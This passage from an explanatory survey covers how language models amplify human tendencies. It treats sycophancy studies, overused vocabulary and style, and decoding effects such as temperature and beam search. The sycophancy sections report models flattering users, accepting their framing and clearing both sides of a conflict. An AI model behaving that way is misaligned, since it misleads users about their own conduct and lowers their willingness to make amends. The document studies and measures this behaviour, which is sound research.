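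ELEPHANT also measures how much a reply protects the user's self-image, which sociologists call face. On the advice questions, the models offered emotional comfort in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They hedged their advice in 87% of replies (20% for people), suggested only ways of coping or thinking differently in 53% (17%), and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% (60%). Models therefore amplify face-saving behaviour, but only some of the excess is sycophancy, because comfort and tact are often appropriate.

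### Effects on users

In three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect the people who receive them. In two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts, then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

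| Difference between approval and criticism, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

A warmer tone didn't significantly change these effects, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use the same source again. If the people who judge answers for preference training react the same way, they will reward agreement.

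None of the experiments had a neutral condition. Participants who received approval rated themselves as more in the right than those who received criticism, but this could be because approval raised their ratings or because criticism lowered the other group's. The experiments show that the choice between approval and criticism matters, but not how far a typical assistant moves users from what they would have believed without it.

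### Which people to compare with

The 39% human rate comes mostly from strangers on Reddit, who wrote 2,988 of the 3,027 human answers. Professional advice columnists wrote the other 39. The Reddit comments are the highest-rated ones on each post, and voters may prefer blunter advice than the average commenter gives. Cheng and colleagues found similar results for the Reddit verdicts when online crowdworkers judged the posts instead, but the crowdworkers were also strangers to the people who wrote the posts.

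Friends speaking face to face and paid advisers might endorse the user more often, since they have a relationship or a client to keep. If friends did so in 70% of their explicit replies, the gap would shrink from 48 points to 17, and the ratio from 2.2 to 1.25. The gap would disappear only if friends reached 87%. But a friend may also know the other person in the conflict and have to live with the consequences of bad advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the ELEPHANT paper that this limits flattery, and they acknowledge that Reddit may not represent advice in close relationships.

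Forum comments are a better human baseline than conversations between friends for testing whether a model exaggerates its training text, because models learn from the web, where few such private conversations appear. To measure what changes when someone consults a model, researchers should compare the model with whoever that person would have asked instead, which may be a friend, a therapist or nobody. Neither comparison shows whether the advice is sound, because friends flatter too.

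Klem and Peters also adopted a test from a later version of ELEPHANT that doesn't require choosing a human adviser. It presents the same conflict twice, once from each side, and asks whether the narrator is at fault. A model that clears both narrators has probably sided with whoever was speaking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accessed through its API, cleared both in 82.3% of pairs. However, the model could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so a judge who thought neither side was to blame would also clear both. People who hear one side of a story may also side with the narrator, but Klem and Peters did not give the pairs to people.

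### Whether users perceive flattery

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' replies as sycophantic, although the word describes insincere behaviour meant to win someone's approval. Asking "Are you sure?" may measure only how stable a model's answers are, and a model that adapts to a user's description of themselves may be personalising its answer rather than flattering them. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" when there is no evidence of how people perceive the behaviour.

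The objection applies more to the word "sycophancy" than to the measurements. A reply that approves of leaving rubbish in a park does so whether or not the reader notices flattery, and researchers can still compare how often models and people give such replies. Perception would also be a poor test on its own, because successful flattery goes unnoticed. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants who talked to the approving model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% among those who talked to the critical one.

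*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that directly measures how sycophantic people perceive a chatbot to be. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final questionnaire has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the study that established the scale, chatbots instructed to flatter scored 4.09 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for chatbots instructed to challenge the user. A further study with new participants found a smaller gap, 3.94 to 2.92. Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, which suggests that people object to some parts of sycophancy and enjoy others.

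The scale addresses part of the objection, because people can recognise flattery in a chatbot that researchers have told to flatter. But the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and the user being praised may judge it differently. The raters also scored only chatbots, so the studies provide no human base rate. Raters could supply one by scoring conversations with friends, strangers and professional advisers on the same eight items.

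### Differences among current models

The models in the two studies by Cheng's group date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since had reason to change them, especially after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for excessive flattery. Klem and Peters tested newer models on Reddit posts and the two-sided conflicts, using both the programming interface (API), which most researchers use, and the consumer app.

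| Model | Sycophantic responses through the API | Sycophantic responses in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These averages combine emotional comfort, hedging, acceptance of the user's framing and clearing both sides of a conflict. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app, so studies that use only the API may underestimate the sycophancy most users see. DeepSeek's overall decrease comes from the two-sided conflicts, where its rate fell from 82.3% to 43.0%. The apps' system prompts may explain the differences, but the study could not isolate their effect. The comparison includes no human rates for these behaviours.

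*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tests whether models agree more when the wording of a question invites agreement. The first version, in July, covered 45 models, and the October version covers 106. The questions concern 20 choices with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options in each pair so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. Models could answer only "yes" or "no". The table shows how often they said yes.

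| Form of the question | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names given | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In the first form, older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", while newer ones agreed less. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This difference depended on the wording of the question. In the "Should I go with" form, older models also agreed less after "right?", and release date did not predict the size of the drop. Newer models seem to resist the phrase "right?" more than they resist the user's wish for agreement. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, 105 of the 106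 models agreed more, by an average of 24 points. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more after this statement.

Parikh measured only agreement, because a model that declines to choose may also answer "no". The study therefore cannot show that newer models stay neutral more often. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives mixed evidence on neutrality. GPT-5 took no explicit position less often than the older GPT-4o on advice questions (57% against 79%), but more often on statements about harmful acts (92% against 78%).

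The tag-question results also lack a human base rate. Parikh cites conversation research finding that people generally prefer to agree with an assessment, and that a tag such as "right?" pushes the listener further towards confirming it. Models that agree less after "right?" may therefore fall below the human rate on such questions, but establishing this would require human answers to the same 20 choices.

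## Style and vocabulary

Style is easier to compare with a human rate than sycophancy is, because researchers can count words, punctuation and sentence structures in any human text. Assistants use thousands of words and phrases more often than people do, some at least a hundred times as often, and avoid others. Base models stay much closer to human rates. The overused phrases differ between companies and change from one version of a model to the next, which is a clue to why assistants overuse them.

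### Measuring stylistic excess

Researchers measure a model's own rate of using a word or stylistic feature, usually per thousand or ten thousand words, by comparing its continuations of human texts, or its articles on matched topics, with what people wrote. Another method tracks a word's frequency in a growing collection, such as scientific abstracts, and looks for a jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The jump reflects a mixture, because people wrote some of the new texts, models wrote others, and many authors edited model output.

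Even two pages by the same person differ in style, so measuring the gap between model and human text requires a baseline. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the gap by how much two consecutive passages of human text differ.

The human text used for comparison should also predate ChatGPT. Counts by the Pew Research Center show that phrases models favour have since become more common on the web. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. In their experiment with 496 people, participants adopted a chatbot's words after a short exchange with it. A comparison with human writing from 2026 could therefore understate how much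 a model overuses such words.

### Grammar and vocabulary before and after post-training

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) has the most closely matched comparison of human and model text. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and television scripts. They gave six models the first passage, asked each for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. They dropped every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290 texts. They then counted 66 features from a scheme by the linguist Douglas Biber.

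GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. It used "that" clauses as subjects, as in "that he left surprised her", 2.6 times as often, and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. It used passives that name no agent about half as often. All four instruction-trained models used the first three features more than people did, which makes their prose dense and full of nouns. The two base models, both versions of Llama 3, used most features at close to human rates. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models were no closer to human rates than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

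The words that each model overused most show the same divide.

| Model | Most overused words, with multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | camaraderie 162, tapestry 155, intricate 119 |
| GPT-4o Mini | camaraderie 171, tapestry 147, palpable 145 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-trained | unease 63, palpable 47, continuation 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | unease 101, continuation 52, palpable 48 |
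| Llama 3 70B, base | bananas 31, paperback 30, bam 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Deborah 52, Rambo 22, Matty 20 |

The smaller base model's 52-fold excess of "Deborah" comes largely from one output that repeated the name 308 times. "Tapestry", by contrast, appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs, whatever the genre. A few entries result from the task, such as "continuation", which comes from replies that opened with "Here is the continuation of the text". Instruction-trained models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, which is consistent with assistants' low toxicity.

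The largest ratios are based on small human counts. If GPT-4o used "tapestry" once in each output that contained it, the word appeared only about a dozen times in the human passages. Chance could easily move the ratio by 30%, but it could not create an excess of this size.

A simple classifier that added up the evidence from each feature could tell the base models' text from human text about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the instruction-trained models, its accuracy was typically above 90%. The base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 share their initial training text, so that text cannot explain the difference between them. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction training introduced the bias in word choice.

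### Word surges in biomedical abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for the same preferences in published writing. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share that contained each word. For 2024 they compared p, the observed share, with q, the share expected if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued.

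"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a far more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2024, 454 words exceeded the researchers' thresholds for excess use, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak of the pandemic. The 2021 words were almost entirely subject words such as "respiratory". Of the 2024 words, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

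A surge of this kind gives a minimum for how many abstracts a model helped to write. If a model processed a fraction f of them, and a fraction m of those contain the word, then

p − q = f × (m − q)

Since m cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed f, the share of abstracts that a model processed. The 5.2-point gap for "potential" therefore means that f is at least 5.2%. Combining words raises this minimum. A set of ten common words gave 13.4% and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, so Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5%.

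Dividing the same equation by q shows that a surge understates the preference behind it:

p / q = 1 + f × (m / q − 1)

If models processed 13.5% of abstracts, a 28-fold rise in "delves" means those abstracts contained the word about 200 times as often as the rest. If models processed 30%, the factor is about 90. Reinhart and colleagues measured a range for GPT-4o's ten most overused words that includes 90 but ends somewhat below 200.

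These calculations assume that other authors did not change their habits. Kobak and colleagues cannot separate a model's words from words that people picked up from models, though they expect this borrowing to be much smaller and slower. Authors also delete phrases that sound wrong to them, and native English speakers may notice unnatural wording more quickly. This may partly explain why the estimated minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China and South Korea.

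### Habits of the models of late 2026

Developers have since released models that rarely write "delve". To study such habits, which it calls tells, Graphite first had nine models write 10,000 articles each. The models worked from summaries of the human articles, according to Сизов (2026) in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»*. All received the same prompt, which did not ask them to imitate human authors, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*. An October update added Claude Opus 5.5 to the study.

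| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes (human rate = 1) | 0.12 | about 1 | below 0.01 |
| Ornate prose, 0 to 100 (human score 6.65) | 7.91 | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Divergence from human word use | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Words and phrases at twice the human rate or more | about 3,700 | 2,666 | 2,548 |

Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people, and well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often. Yet it uses corrective phrasing, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 makes comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often. Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models, and 65% of them each appear in only one model family. Even Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, share only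 45% of the tells found in either.

Removing a well-known sign of AI writing does not by itself make prose sound natural. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gave different models the same 900 English questions. Claude Fable 5.2 used about one em dash per 20 replies, down from 6.4 per reply for its predecessor. Its replies were also 43% shorter, but that explains little of the 99% drop. When the two models were compared on how natural they sounded, the newer one won an estimated 25% of the time.

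Graphite, a marketing firm, has published its articles and counts for others to check. Its ratios for individual phrases are probably too high because of how it chose the phrases. It searched for phrases that were frequent in model text and at least twice as common there as in human text, then highlighted striking cases. Suppose 100 phrases each occur 250 times in a model's articles and would occur 10 times, on average, in the same amount of human writing. Each phrase's true ratio is 25. By chance, about seven of them will occur five times or fewer in the human sample, which gives them a ratio of 50 or more and puts them at the top of the list. Graphite could remove this bias by choosing phrases on half of the topics and measuring them on the other half.

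The cut-off also makes model families look more distinct than they are. If Claude uses a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and GPT uses it at 1.9 times, the phrase counts as characteristic of Claude alone.

The divergence score avoids both problems because it covers word use as a whole. By this measure, Opus 5.5's word use is 19% closer to that of people than Opus 5's is, while Astra's is 8% further away than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Yet Opus 5.5 has only 4% fewer tells than Opus 5, which is possible because rare phrases contribute little to an overall score, just as they contribute little to a model's training loss. The score for ornate prose is the least reliable of the four measures because Claude Opus 5 graded the articles, including its own.

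### "Not X but Y" in different genres

The excess of corrective phrasing may depend on genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted emphatic corrections such as "not X, but Y" and "Not X. Y." in texts by three sizes of Claude and in seven kinds of human writing. The prompts named a genre but never mentioned the figure of speech.

| Genre | Human texts, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | Ratio |
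|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Only the differences for speeches and informal answers are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for running seven tests. The samples are small, and the models' rate for informal answers comes from about one occurrence in all their text in that genre. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and Theodore Roosevelt, among others, so the comparison also mixes genre with period.

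The counting program also makes errors, which affect the two results differently. Boggia checked an Italian version against passages that two people had labelled. In model text, 82% of the cases it flagged were real corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people use words like "but" in many other ways. If the English version flagged false cases in the same proportions and missed similar shares of real ones, the true rates for speeches would be about 2.5 for people and 27 for models, an elevenfold excess. For informal answers, they would be 1.4 for people and 1.1 for models, which is a very small gap. The overuse in speeches is therefore better supported than the underuse in informal answers.

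An overused phrase can also change form. Сизов reports that Opus 5.5 now avoids "this isn't X, it's Y", but Graphite found that the model uses a similar phrase, "is more than a … it", 98 times as often as people do.

### Repeated names and narrower variation

In fiction the excess is easiest to see in characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, in which names such as Elara and Elias kept returning. They measured repetition as the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name:

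Σ cᵢ (cᵢ − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the number of named characters. The average was 7.3%, about the value expected if every author chose among 14 equally popular names. This measures mode collapse. As evidence of amplification, Mozo Quesada and colleagues rely on earlier work that found certain names to be orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human text.

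Banning the familiar names only led the models to settle on new favourites, many of them not real names. It worked much better to have the models write each story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with a probability for each, from which a program drew one set at random. This alone cut repetition by 89%. The models could therefore supply many suitable names, but did not use them when they wrote a story straight through.

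Models also reduce the variety of human text when they rewrite it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Across datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variance of a score for writing complexity by 21% to 50%. If a model moved every text the same fraction k of the way towards a common style, the variance would shrink to (1 − k)² of its original value, so these reductions correspond to moving each text 11% to 29% of the way. The variance can shrink without any change in average complexity, so a comparison of average rates could miss the effect.

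The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. However, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of student essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

Sourati and colleagues also found that the variance of complexity in published text fell after ChatGPT's release among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. These trends are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release, although it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. In the news articles, changes in the share of machine-written text did not predict changes in variance.

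*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared text from language models with *New York Times* articles. It found that newer, instruction-trained models used less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than older models without such training, while the newspaper's own language had changed little. Because the instruction-trained models were also newer, the comparison cannot show whether the training or some other change between older and newer models reduced the variety.

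### Different habits from similar text

Developers train their models on broadly similar collections of web text. A habit that came from this text alone, or from likelihood training itself, should therefore appear in every model. But most of the tells that Graphite found appear in only one model family, and a single update nearly eliminated Claude's em dashes. These findings suggest a cause that varies between developers and versions. Post-training is the obvious candidate, and the contrast between Llama's base and instruction-trained versions supports it.

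The inference has limits because developers select and filter their text differently, and some habits are already present in base models. All four versions of Llama 3 that Reinhart and colleagues tested, including the base models, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people do, while both GPT-4o models did so less often. Decoding can also magnify a small difference. If one model gives two near-synonyms probabilities of 52% and 48%, and another reverses them, greedy decoding makes each model use only the word it gives 52%.

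However, decoding that favours probable text does not explain some of the evidence well. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models overuse rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns, compared with paraphrases. Favouring probable words should make rare sequences less common, unless post-training had already made them probable for the model.

An article in Scientific American suggests that a model may prime itself with words it has already used. That would explain the output with 308 Deborahs, but not why "tapestry" turns up in nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's separate outputs, because the model generates each one without access to the others.

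Even if post-training is the main source, the habits could come from the example answers or from the judges. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In that case the examples were enough to produce the habit. Juzek and Ward's work on words like "delve" does not rule out the judges' preferences as a source, and OpenAI's account of why several GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins also points to training. The source of habits that several model families share is harder to identify, because judges with similar tastes would produce them, and so would developers training on one another's output. Giving one base model several kinds of post-training, and several base models the same kind, would show which habits come from post-training and which come from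 the base model.

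## Decoding methods that favour probable text

Decoding that favours probable text would distort the rates of features found in human text even if a model had learned its data perfectly. It explains much of the amplification in translation systems, which tend to choose the more common word, and most of the repetition in text from older models. It is a weaker explanation for current assistants' habits, many of which remain when the temperature is 1.

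### How temperature changes a choice

A token's probability is proportional to e^score, and temperature sampling divides the score by the temperature T. Since e^(score/T) equals (e^score)^(1/T), the rule raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the rule squares each probability.

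| Option's probability | Its rivals | Its probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | one at 40% | 69% |
| 5% | one at 95% | 0.3% |
| 8% | 46 at 2% each | 26% |

The 5% option almost disappears, while the 8% option more than triples because each of its alternatives is even rarer. At a temperature of 0.25, the 8% option would reach 85%, and greedy decoding would always pick it. These methods amplify the most probable option at each choice, even if it is rare overall, and usually make the others less probable. The second most probable option can also gain if the remaining options are rare enough.

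The rule acts on individual tokens, so a property that people express in many ways can become less common even if most human text has it. Suppose that 60% of replies to a message begin with one of ten rude words, each with a probability of 6%, and the other 40% all begin with "Thanks". At a temperature of 0.5, "Thanks" rises to 82% and the rude words fall to a combined 18%. Low temperatures favour whatever has a standard wording, which is one way a stock phrase could become more common.

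Nucleus sampling has a much smaller effect on the tokens it keeps. With p = 0.9, it discards at most a tenth of the probability, so it can make a token at most 1.11 times as probable given the same preceding text.

### Majority defaults in translation

Taori and Hashimoto give a simple example of how always choosing the most likely output exaggerates a majority. A program has to label photographs of female health workers as nurses or doctors. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two, and the training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors. A program that draws labels at random in the learned proportions labels two thirds of the women as nurses, while one that always chooses the more likely label does so for all of them. The second program is also more accurate (67% compared with 56%), so a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to accept the distortion.

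Machine translation is a good place to test this because researchers can compare each output with a human translation of the same sentence, and translation systems have long used beam search. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with plain sampling for translating German into English. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Beam search normally scores higher, so to match the scores, they stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data and compared it with a fully trained model that used plain sampling.

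At equal translation quality, plain sampling reproduced 35% of the occurrences of "she" in the human translations, and beam search reproduced 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search recovered more of the male pronouns and never replaced a male pronoun with a female one. But the two models also differed in training. A barely trained model may not yet have learned when to write "she", so beam search may account for only part of the gap.

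Their tests of fully trained models avoid this problem. At temperature 1, word frequencies differed from those in the human translations about as much as two sets of human translations differ from each other. The share of outputs that mostly copied the source sentence was also close to the share in the training data, whereas beam search raised it. Beam search also shifted pronouns towards men in translations into English, but towards the female pronoun "sie" in translations into German. "Sie" also means "they" and "you", which makes it more common than "er" ("he"). A bias towards the more common word would therefore explain both shifts, while a general bias towards men would explain only the shift in English.

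Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found much the same in translation between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. Plain samples mostly reproduced the sentence lengths and word frequencies of the data, while beam search output deviated from them. But the samples were worse translations, averaging 22.4 on another measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 28.6 for beam search.

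The same bias affects sentence structure. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (Luo, Cherry and Foster, 2024) compared human and machine translations of a million English sentences into each of three languages, and counted how often the translation of a word kept its grammatical structure. In French, human translators kept it 37.9% of the time, and models using beam search kept it 44.7% of the time. The gap was largest for structures that human translators kept about half the time. Under plain sampling, the models kept the English structure less often than people did, possibly because of a training technique that spreads some probability over all tokens.

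The arithmetic of temperature may explain this, since beam search also favours probable options. At a temperature of 0.5, a pattern with a 44% share and ten equally common rivals rises by 42 percentage points. A pattern at 90% can gain at most 10 points, and one at 5% falls because each of its ten rivals is more common. Luo and colleagues also found increases for structures that translators rarely keep, and suspect that the design of translation models causes them. But a rare structure can be the most probable option if each alternative is rarer, like the 8% option in the table, so the same preference for probable options may explain these increases too.

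Beam search sometimes finds a better translation than the one it returns. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, translated English sentences in which a pronoun reveals a worker's gender. For German, beam search found 20 translations of each sentence, and the most probable one had the right gender 59% of the time. Choosing among the same 20 by matching gender to the pronoun raised this to 74% without changing the model. The errors began in the model, which gave the wrong translations higher probabilities, but always returning the most probable translation discarded correct alternatives.

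### Text that is too probable

In open-ended writing, searching for probable text leads to repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, with 5,000 passages for each decoding rule. The table shows how predictable the text was to GPT-2 itself, measured as perplexity, and how often a passage ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a text equally hard to predict.

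| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% |

GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase recurs, so a rule that always takes the most probable token can't easily leave a loop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that likelihood training itself is at fault because it gives too much probability to repeats and frequent words. The table supports this only in part. If GPT-2 does overrate repetition, the error rarely causes loops under plain sampling, since plain samples ended in a loop slightly less often than human text did. The high perplexity of plain samples does point to a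 fault in the model, because a model that imitated people perfectly would produce text as predictable as theirs.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less predictable than the output of beam search because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but probability alone would produce a similar gap, because even a perfect imitator's most probable text can be unlike anything a person would write. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence has about 60, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though each one is less probable.

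Translation systems provide an extreme example. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation and tested it on 2,169 English sentences. The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, but only because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. Replacing it with the exact search cut the BLEU score from 30.3 to 2.1.

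Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the model is at fault when its most probable translation is empty. Eikema and Aziz note that the empty translation is still rare under plain sampling. When they drew 1,000 samples per sentence, it appeared for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and the test set, and for those sentences it appeared only about once on average. An output with a probability of one in a thousand can still be the most probable if the remaining probability is spread over thousands of good translations.

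Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a perfectly trained model could have the same problem. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways to write a paper's abstract, and one training example in a trillion is one of ten faulty texts. The perfect model's most probable output would be a faulty text, although plain sampling would produce one only once in a trillion attempts. In their tests, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the base model LLaMA 7B, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions fine-tuned on complete answers.

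Meister and colleagues propose typical sampling as a remedy. At each step, the method computes each token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, and the average surprise that plain sampling would produce. It keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to that average until their probabilities reach at least a chosen total, then samples from them. In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the average is 1.21 nats. The word "the" has a surprise of 1.11 and "all", the most probable word, 0.82. With a chosen total of 0.2, one of the settings the researchers tested, the method keeps only "the".

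Typical sampling therefore avoids always choosing the most probable word, but it doesn't restore human rates. In the example, it would raise "the" from 33% to 100%. In stories by a fine-tuned GPT-2, its repetition score was 0.30, close to the human score of 0.28. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 also scored 0.30, and plain sampling scored 0.26. Readers rated all the methods similarly, between 4.09 and 4.15.

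### The order of choices in diffusion models

In most language models, a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded is plain sampling. This is not always true of diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. The sampling method therefore determines which blanks are filled first as well as which words fill them. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of order can amplify stereotypes.

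The default rule of one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and redraws the rest. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, a blank that draws "she" is more likely to be redrawn than one that draws "he". Measured in LLaDA, this effect multiplies the odds of the more probable option by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% option to about 22%.

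To separate the sampler's effect from the model's, Che and colleagues read LLaDA's probabilities for male and female pronouns before it had filled any blanks, then had it write stories about people in 60 occupations. On average, the default sampler raised the odds of the more probable gender to the power 1.80, so odds of two to one became about three and a half to one. The temperature of 0.5 contributed to this figure. A rule that chose which blanks to fill without considering the word drawn for each still gave a power of 1.53.

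LLaDA's initial probabilities implied that 66% of the managers in its stories would be women, but only 21% were women in the finished stories. The order in which LLaDA fills in the blanks explains this reversal better than a rule that favours the majority, which would have raised the 66%. When the sampler fills the most certain blanks first, the words it writes before the first pronoun tend to make a male character more likely. For prompts where the initial probabilities were nearly even between men and women, the share of men was 55% when LLaDA filled one blank per step and 80% when it filled four.

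Raising the temperature doesn't remove the default rule's bias. At temperature 1, it gave almost the same answer every time to 14% to 16% of survey questions, even though the model's probabilities were spread over several answers. To correct the bias, Che and colleagues draw the pronoun first, in proportion to the model's initial probabilities, and then use the sampler to generate the rest of the story. This brought the power down to 1.04, close to the 1 that exact sampling would give.

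They also tested Qwen2.5 7B, which generates one token at a time, like most assistants. Women made up 78.6% of its characters under plain sampling and 81.7% under greedy decoding. If the chance of a woman had been 78.6% for every prompt, greedy decoding would have made nearly all the characters women. The small increase suggests that for most prompts the model already gave one gender a probability close to 100%, leaving decoding little to amplify.

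### Excess that remains under plain sampling

If decoding caused an excess, it should vanish under plain sampling. Much of it does in translation, but current assistants often show little change. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether seven models infer nonexistent connections more readily than people do. All seven exceeded the human level on one of three tasks at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Four did so on the second task and five on the third. Bang and colleagues' simulated voters also exaggerated party differences under plain sampling.

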